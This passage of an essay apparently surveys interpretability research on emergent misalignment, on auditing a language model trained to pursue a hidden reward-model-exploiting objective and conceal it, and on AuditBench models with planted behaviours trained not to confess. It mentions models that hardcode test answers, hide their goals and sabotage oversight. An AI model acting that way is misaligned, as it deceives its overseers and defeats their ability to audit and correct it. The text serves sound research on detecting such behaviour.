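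These models are a good test of multiple realizability because different training data gave them roughly the same broad disposition. A detector built for one model might work on the others if the disposition has one mechanism, but if it has several, a developer could remove one from a model and leave another in place. The test is fair only if the models' dispositions match, and sometimes they don't. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

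### A direction from two averages

Most comparisons of these models start with a misalignment direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed one from 50 questions, each paired with a misaligned answer and an aligned one. They ran a fine-tuned model on every answer and averaged a layer's activations over the answer's tokens. Then they subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one and took the mean over all the questions:

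$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_i^{\,\text{aligned}}\right)$$

To compare the directions of two models, researchers use cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Layers in large models have thousands of activations per token, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. With 5,120 activations, their cosine similarity is usually within 0.03 of zero.

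Anna Soligo and colleagues compared misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found similarities mostly above 0.8. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, specifies that this held in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues also removed one model's direction from its activations at every layer, which cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers. They didn't conclude that misalignment is one-dimensional, since a single direction can be effective even if the full representation is more complicated.

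### Three attention heads that recur

Two networks could compute the same direction in different ways, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads that produce it. They fine-tuned three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports.

For each of the three copies, the researchers patched the outputs of all 368 heads in the layers before layer 23 into the original model, one head at a time. They measured how far each patch turned the original's activations at layer 23 towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for every copy. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001.

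They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote answers. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads reverted | Five random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
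| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter for the financial and sports models. The evidence is weaker for the medical model, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. All three models still gave some misaligned answers, so these heads are probably only part of the mechanism.

Sharing heads doesn't prove that the models use them in the same way, since one head can serve several functions. Haseeb and Tahir tested this by moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They scored how much more probable a model made a fixed misaligned answer than an aligned one, and calculated what share of the heads' usual effect a donor could supply:

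$$R=\frac{S_{\text{donor}}-S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{original}}}$$

The subscripts show whose head outputs the model used. The financial model, for example, had an average score of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads, and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical model's heads therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or 58%. Haseeb and Tahir calculated the ratio for each prompt before averaging, which gave 0.59 for this pair, the lowest of the six averages. The highest was 1.19, because the sports model's heads had a larger effect in the medical model than the medical model's own heads.

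These results suggest that the shared heads do partly interchangeable work. But the reversion and transfer tests both used only nine prompts, and the ratios for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The fixed answers all came from the medical model, which may favour that model's way of writing. The results also don't show that fine-tuning changed the heads themselves, because a head's output also changes when its input from earlier layers changes. All three models came from one base model, so the study can't show whether other networks would use corresponding heads.

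### Training on code gives a different direction

Medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, a similarity that has nothing to do with harm. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether directions still agree when the training data have a different format. They fine-tuned copies of two base models, one from the Olmo family and one from the Qwen family.

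Li and colleagues fine-tuned some of the copies on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes had also caused emergent misalignment in earlier work. They fine-tuned other copies on the advice and the tastes rewritten as code. For example, a question about music became a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music, and the answer became a function that returns the original sentence about recorders.

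| Training data compared | Base model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and medical advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

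The third row is especially informative because its two datasets give the same bad medical advice and differ only in format. On average, data formatted as code produced about half as much misalignment as the same content formatted as conversation.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that one direction works for all models could therefore have made this model more misaligned.

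A low cosine similarity between the advice and code directions is weaker evidence of two separate mechanisms than it seems. Each direction is the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers, which can include wording and subject matter as well as harmful intent. Suppose a direction had just three components: harmful intent, advice-like wording and code-like wording. If the medical model's direction were (1, 5, 0) and the code model's were (1, 0, 5), they would contain the same harmful intent, but their similarity would be only 1/26, or about 0.04.

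High similarity can be misleading in the same way. If two models had unrelated kinds of harmful intent but similar wording, their directions might be (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), with a similarity of 0.96. Soligo and colleagues' removal experiments are therefore better evidence of a common mechanism than the similarities alone.

Wang and colleagues found a feature common to GPT-4o models fine-tuned on bad advice and on bad code. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered with each of these to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in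 the fine-tuned models. Two models could share a feature like this even if their overall directions are nearly perpendicular.

A shared component doesn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made the Olmo model worse, though. If that direction were unrelated to misalignment in the medical model, removing it should have had little effect. Perhaps the direction carried something that restrained the model. Li and colleagues didn't include a random direction as a control, so removing the direction may also have damaged the model in a general way.

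### Misalignment that fades with distance

Li and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization from training data. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. The farther away a question was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it from groups of up to 20 questions, which averages out a lot of noise, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single question less well.

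Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to different questions would be. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts in fairly similar ways. This would make sense if the model were extending what it had learned from the training examples to prompts that resembled them.

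The choice of examples matters within a dataset too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%. Response length can also change a result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length. After correcting for it, the researchers could misalign and realign models repeatedly.

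A single mechanism could still produce misalignment across all topics. It might be more active on questions that resemble the training data. This resemblance predicts where misalignment will appear, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms produce it.

### Fine-tunes of one model are not independent

Nadaf points out a limit on Soligo and colleagues' result. Soligo and colleagues used different training data for each model, but they fine-tuned all of them from one checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights. Models that start from the same weights will probably change in similar ways, so the result is weak evidence about models that start from different weights.

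Models fine-tuned from the same starting point aren't independent realizers, so a shared mechanism is only weak evidence that misalignment works the same way in networks that were trained separately. A difference between them is stronger evidence that the mechanism varies, because a shared starting point should make them alike. Li and colleagues' low similarities would be stronger evidence than Soligo and colleagues' high ones if the low similarities reflected misalignment itself and not just the format of the data.

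Nadaf's experiments support a shared mechanism. Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without fine-tuning it on harmful advice, and had it process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, its wording couldn't explain the difference in activations. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and summarized each field by a subspace, which is a small set of directions that can be combined. On a scale where 1 means identical, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

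Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing such a persona subspace from its activations throughout training. Afterwards, none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace instead. Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the mechanism depends on something present in the model before it is fine-tuned on bad advice.

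It is less clear what the intervention removed. The model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it had been trained to give, and Nadaf acknowledges that it may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of its misaligned answers. Either the finished model had other mechanisms producing misaligned answers, or the intervention was weaker after training.

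To find out whether unrelated networks share a mechanism, researchers would have to compare models with different starting points. Before taking the cosine similarity of two directions, they would need to translate between the two models' activations, as in Sun and Toneva's method, because the units of separately trained networks don't correspond. Emergent misalignment may also depend on the starting point. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models.

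### The direction written and the direction read

The number of mechanisms may also depend on where in a network researchers look. Many researchers fine-tune models with a low-rank adapter, a small addition to weights that otherwise stay fixed. The simplest kind adds a single outer product to a matrix of weights, like the grid that stored one memory in the four-weight network, so it changes that matrix's output along only one direction, whatever the input.

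Soligo and colleagues trained a model with this kind of adapter. The direction the adapter wrote into the activations was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction they read from the activations (cosine similarity 0.04), although we might expect the two to match. Nadaf calculates that this similarity is 2.9 standard deviations from what random directions would give, so the two are probably related. When Soligo and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from the adapter's contribution, misaligned answers fell from 17% to 13%. The effects of the two directions on later layers also grew more alike.

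Later layers must therefore convert much of the adapter's output into the misalignment direction that researchers measure. Two adapters could produce outputs in different directions and still lead to the same misalignment direction in later layers. Misalignment would then have several realizers in the weights that fine-tuning adds but only one in the later activations.

Nadaf found a similar gap when trying to prevent misalignment. Removing the persona subspace from the activations during training prevented misalignment completely, but stopping certain weights from changing along the same subspace left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. A developer who knows which direction to monitor in the activations may therefore not know which weights to edit.

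### Closing the usual route

Researchers can also look for alternative realizers by discouraging the usual one. Runjin Chen and colleagues computed persona vectors, directions for character traits, by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be evil with those when it was instructed to be kind. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for moving along such a vector. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Another team penalized features linked to misalignment, but misalignment returned during the second pass through the training data.

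I think these failures are the best evidence here that one network could realize the disposition in more than one way, because the starting weights and the bad examples were the same and only the penalty changed. But Nadaf's stricter method, which removed the subspace entirely instead of penalizing its use, held up for a second pass, with a misalignment rate of 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without it. Perhaps a penalty leaves enough of the original mechanism available for training to build on, or perhaps the persona subspace covers most of the alternative mechanisms.

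Different directions may share one mechanism, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports several distinct directions for refusing requests, and steering with each had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. By Polger and Shapiro's test, alternative directions would count as multiple realization only if they performed the same function in relevantly different ways. They might instead carry the same signal to the same later layers.

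### A style, a persona or a goal

Even if several models share a direction, that direction could represent a writing style, a kind of character, or a goal.

Style seems to be part of what these methods measure. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their directions may include differences in content or style, because the misaligned and aligned answers are different texts. Nadaf's method avoids that problem, and about 82% of the persona subspace it found lay outside a subspace for writing style. But Nadaf built the style subspace from contrasts such as formal versus casual and terse versus florid, which don't cover every kind of style.

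There is more evidence for a persona. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or a character called AntiGPT. Nadaf suggests that fine-tuning changes what the model represents about the author of its text. An author who gives reckless medical advice may well give reckless financial advice too. The security-course result fits this explanation, because an author who writes insecure code for teaching needn't be malicious. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that misalignment was worse when a model still favoured the true answer after learning to state a false one. This also fits, since knowingly stating falsehoods is a sign of a dishonest author.

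Some other results are hard to reconcile with the persona explanation. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for the security-course version was 4.5 to 8.0%, although the explanation predicts that it should be lower.

Li and colleagues also argue that a general evil persona should affect all sorts of questions. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation between misalignment and distance from the insecure-code data was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on those data. But the correlation under the evil instruction was +0.69 in one model and −0.66 in another, where fine-tuning gave almost the same figure, −0.65. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a persona, at least in that second model.

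It is harder to tell whether the direction carries a goal, because most of these experiments only collect answers to separate questions and don't test whether the model adjusts its behaviour to bring about a particular outcome. A model that suggests robbing a bank may be trying to harm the user, or it may only be producing text that a reckless character would write. A persona might have its own preferences, but harmful answers alone don't show what they are.

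Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by convincing the model that a user always does the opposite of what it recommends, so that good advice would harm the user. A model whose goal was to harm this user would then have to give good advice, while a model that had only learned the habits of a bad adviser would probably keep giving bad advice. If removing the misalignment direction made the first model return to bad advice, that direction would be a much better candidate for part of what realizes a goal.

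## A language model with a hidden objective: what a single feature reveals

Nobody had chosen a goal for the models fine-tuned on bad advice, so it is hard to say what they were trying to achieve, if anything. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, trained a model to pursue an objective they had chosen and to hide it, then asked other researchers to find out what it was. Their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, is probably the strongest case that reading features can reveal a goal.

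### An objective chosen in advance

The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from a flawed reward model. A reward model is a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers often use one to train language models. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and disliking answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

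The model's training data described the other five biases, but training never rewarded the model for acting on them. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show these five as well. Marks and colleagues' model did exploit them, which is what we would expect if its objective were to get high scores from reward models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained it on pairs of answers, one of which exploited more biases than the other, it came to exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Another version, fine-tuned only on the answers that exploited the most biases, exploited the trained biases more often than before but the held-out ones less often. Someone who tested only the trained biases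 might have concluded that both versions had the objective.

A harder test is whether the model acts on new information about a bias it has never encountered. Researchers showed it some articles, one of which revealed, for example, that reward models score bullet points highly, and then asked it about a different article. They compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model with how often it did so when the article attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the original model. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Because the original model adjusted its behaviour to new information about what would score well, there is reasonable evidence that it has a goal as defined here, but the evidence is weaker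 for the Llama version.

### The audit

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who didn't know its objective. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective.

Some of the unusual prompts worked because the model had learned to conceal its objective when responding as the assistant. When prompted to continue a third-person passage about "the assistant", it revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples, compared with 1.2% when prompted to write the user's next message. Neither prompt worked on the Llama version, which had been trained in concealment differently.

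Since the successful teams had several tools, their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data for something incriminating.

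### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In its standard version, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations $x$ and calculates a strength $f_i$ for each direction $d_i$ in its long list, setting negative strengths to zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

$$\hat x = c + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and every direction has length 1. Training adjusts the directions and the way the strengths are calculated so as to minimize

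$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1+f_2+\dots+f_m)$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate copies. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the list contains the directions (1, 0) for recipes, (0, 1) for chocolate and (0.71, 0.71) for chocolate in recipes. The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (2, 2) from the first two directions, each with strength 2, or from the third alone with strength 2.8. The penalty is lower for the third, because 2.8 is less than the other two directions' combined strength of 4. So the choice of features depends partly on the penalty, which is one reason Smith doubts that a list of features can be treated as a full description of a network.

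The autoencoder supplies only directions and strengths, so researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what those texts have in common.

In the Llama version, Sheshadri and colleagues added up each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their training set, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, wrote numbers with needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. These habits have little in common except that they all appear in the invented study. The feature also responded to the documents themselves, including their mentions of the study.

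In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning, so a label based on that model would hardly have pointed to a hidden objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they picked this feature out of the 20, and they say they're unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual units in even very large models without first training an autoencoder. If that is right, an auditor could look for a concept among the model's own units.

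### Concept, cause and goal

There are at least three things a feature like this might show, and each needs more evidence than the last.

There is good evidence that the model represents the concept of reward-model bias. One feature links at least five unrelated-looking habits to the documents that describe them, and the model could explain the connection in words before it learned to conceal it.

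The second is that the representation helps to produce the behaviour. The feature's activity alone can't establish this, since the feature might only register that the model has just done something the study mentions. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this by suppressing the feature. Other Anthropic researchers suppressed features for reward-model bias in the original model, and the habit in question weakened or disappeared in the few answers they traced. That supports a causal role, at least in those answers.

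The third is that the feature *is* the goal, and I don't know of any intervention that comes close to showing this. A model trained to warn people about biased reward models would need the same concept, although its goal would be nearly the opposite. The Llama feature was also active on the invented documents, where the model was reading about the biases rather than exploiting them. So we can't tell from the feature's activity whether the model wants to please a reward model or is just thinking about one.

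A better test would suppress the feature and check whether the model stops exploiting biases of every kind, including held-out ones and ones it has just read about. The model should still be able to describe those biases when asked, because otherwise the researchers may have only removed its knowledge of them. Passing this test would show only that the feature is a necessary part of whatever carries the goal. The feature might not specify the goal, just as a thermostat needs its temperature sensor to hold a room at 20 degrees but the sensor doesn't set that target.

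### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Marks and colleagues' result comes from one model, whose training may have made it unusually easy to interpret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *AuditBench* by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. Others are closer to mannerisms, such as growing peppier during a conversation.

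The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some copies of the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stricter one also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods produced 56 models.

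An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. With nothing but ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Five of the added tools read or altered activations, and their average effect depended on the training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average change in success rate |
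|---|---|---|
| Documents | milder | up 6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | milder | less than 1 point |
| Documents | stricter | down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | stricter | down 3.8 points |

The averages include steering towards honesty, which made models admit to faults they didn't have and led the agent to follow false leads. But sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model. They did help in particular cases. When the behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, seeing the autoencoder's features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 on the copy with documents and milder concealment. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with another tool that reads activations, and in 15 with a tool that only wrote part of the model's reply for it.

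No reading tool worked equally well on all the models. One possible explanation is that documents and demonstrations produce different mechanisms for the same behaviour. A model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour may represent it as a topic, which a reading tool can detect, while a model that has only seen demonstrations may learn the behaviour without representing it that way.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it measures whether an agent guesses correctly and doesn't compare the mechanisms. The agent sometimes missed evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Still, the results are a reason for caution about Marks and colleagues' model, which also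 learned its biases from documents. A goal that emerged gradually, without any text that named it, might leave no such feature.

### Translating activations into text

Labelling features takes work, and a fixed list of features can miss the one that matters. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations directly. *LatentQA*, for instance, presents a model that answers open-ended questions about activations. The model is trained on activations paired with questions and answers, so researchers must already know the answers for the training examples.

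Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided that requirement with what they call a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives activations $h$ and writes a short text, $V(h)$. The second sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

Both copies first learn from summaries written by another model, because the texts would otherwise be gibberish. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The texts often get details wrong. For example, the text for a passage about Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens.

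The researchers tried this on Marks and colleagues' model, using training text that didn't include the invented documents. An AI auditor would ask for a recipe, notice that it contained chocolate, and find that the activations were described as an example of known reward-model biases. It could identify the root cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

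The text may not have come from the activations. The copy that wrote it started with the weights of the hidden-objective model, so it had indirectly learned about the Oxford study too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves suggest that training drew out this latent knowledge. A useful control would be to give the same copy activations from a model that had never had the objective. If it still wrote about reward models, the text would be coming from its own weights rather than from the activations.

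Another of their experiments used such a translation to change behaviour. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They then took the text describing one token's activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The behaviour depended on the size of the promised reward and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

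This is causal evidence about a representation of reward, but the edit seems to have changed what the model took to be rewarded. Its tendency to go along with rewards may have stayed the same and led it to a different number. In the maze network, editing channel 55 similarly changed the cheese's apparent location without changing the mouse's attraction to it.

### A goal without its realizer

Translating activations into text has become more important as hopes for a complete account of networks' mechanisms have faded. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the year to December 2026 the team moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translation is proving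 more tractable. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

In one sense, a translation has already identified a goal without locating its realizer. The auditor learned that the model was exploiting reward-model biases without learning which weights or circuits made it do so. Multiple realizability makes this approach attractive, because two networks might carry the same goal along unrelated directions and still yield the same description. An auditor could then test the description without finding the mechanism, for instance by telling the model about a new bias and observing how it responds.

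But a translation can only cover what the activations represent. If a tendency is built into the way a network works, as in Dennett's chess program, there may be nothing to translate. The text may also name a concept without showing whether it is something the model pursues, something it avoids, or just part of what it is reading. And removing the goal, or predicting whether a backup would replace it, still requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

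Auditors who translate activations into text still have to choose which layer to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got their result from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they translated activations from about two-thirds of the way through, they often found particular biases in the texts but no mention of reward models. An auditor who read only that later layer would have learned about the model's odd habits but missed its objective.

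## A Sokoban planner and a preference direction: one mechanism serving different goals

The teams that audited the hidden-objective model were looking for an unknown goal. Researchers can also start from a mechanism they understand and ask which goal it serves. Understanding the mechanism may not be enough to identify the goal, since the same route planner can direct an ambulance to a hospital or a robber to a bank. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a good test because researchers have worked out much of how it plans.

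### Plans on a grid

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes each. The network gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its activations carry over from one move to the next, so it can keep a plan in memory while following it. Probes could predict the direction of a box's movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

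Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the Sokoban network's plan without probes. Like the maze network, this network has channels that match the layout of the board. In 20 of its 96 channels, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. Ten more channels do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels path channels.

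Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the box and agent channels could change the agent's move in 88.1% of cases. The path channels therefore hold a plan that the network uses.

### How the plan grows

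The network builds its plan from both ends. Some of its weights respond to boxes in the picture of the board by activating path channels at the box, while others respond to targets by activating the squares that lead into them. Small grids of weights called kernels then extend these fragments by one square at a time. For the channel that represents pushes to the right, a simplified version of the rule is

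$$r_{\text{new}}(x)=f\big(p\,r(x-1)+q\,r(x+1)+s(x)\big)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the channel's activation at square $x$, and $p$ and $q$ are positive weights that extend the plan forward and backward. The signal $s(x)$ comes from the board and is positive at a box and just before a target, and negative at walls and on the target itself, where the plan should stop.

Suppose a corridor has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The channel first becomes active at squares 1 and 5. The forward kernel then activates square 2 and the backward kernel activates square 4, and in the next step both activate square 3. The active squares now form a complete plan to push the box right from each of the first five squares. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets the plan turn corners. These kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to turn only when it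 can't continue straight.

The same kernels also remove bad plans, because they spread negative activations as well as positive ones. In one level, a path growing backward from the target turned right and ran into a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it until another route replaced it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. If two routes from the same square remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one dominates.

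Four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels. Networks of other designs might plan differently.

### What makes the network pursue the targets

The input picture of the board gives the locations of the targets, much as a thermostat's dial gives the set temperature. Each kind of square has its own colour, and the network pursues targets because the weights that process the picture respond to the target colour by starting a path that leads to the target. The picture alone doesn't make targets something to pursue, since it shows walls just as clearly.

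The extension kernels would work equally well with other destinations. If a researcher changed the first set of weights to start the backward paths from a different colour, the same kernels should build plans to push boxes onto squares of that colour. Someone who examined only the kernels would know how the network plans but not where it will send the boxes.

The network already uses this kind of mechanism for two purposes. The box-movement channels find paths from boxes to targets, while the agent-movement channels also find paths from the agent to a box. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, so the two uses don't share a single set of weights.

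It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each plan was. The 2025 study argues that the path channels themselves resemble one, since targets add positive activations, obstacles add negative ones, and the path with the stronger activation usually wins. It therefore calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The network does seem to have a goal, because it gets boxes onto targets in levels it has never seen and abandons routes that don't work. But the activations are an unusual measure of value, because they don't fall as a path gets longer, even though the network lost points for every step during training.

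### A direction for preferences

An evaluation might seem more closely tied to a particular goal than a planner is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether one evaluative representation can serve characters with opposed preferences. In their terms, a system that represents an ice cream as cold describes it, and one that represents it as good evaluates it.

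They gave the language models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, using what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. In such a model, the appeal of task $i$ varies around an average $\mu_i$ with a spread $\sigma_i$, and the probability of choosing it over task $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

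where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better task 76% of the time. The researchers looked for the utilities that made the observed choices most probable.

They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations $x$ at the end of the user's message:

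$$\hat\mu = w\cdot x+b$$

The weights $w$ define the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from the probe's training data, it was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

A probe could predict the utilities well just from what a task is about, because a model that usually refuses harmful requests will also rank them low. To check for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. This second probe predicted the utilities less accurately, especially on new topics.

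### The same direction under an evil persona

A stronger test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They had the model process answers that fulfilled the requests, first as its usual assistant and then after a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty. The table shows how much higher each probe scored the harmful tasks than the harmless ones in Gemma's case:

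| Probe | Usual assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

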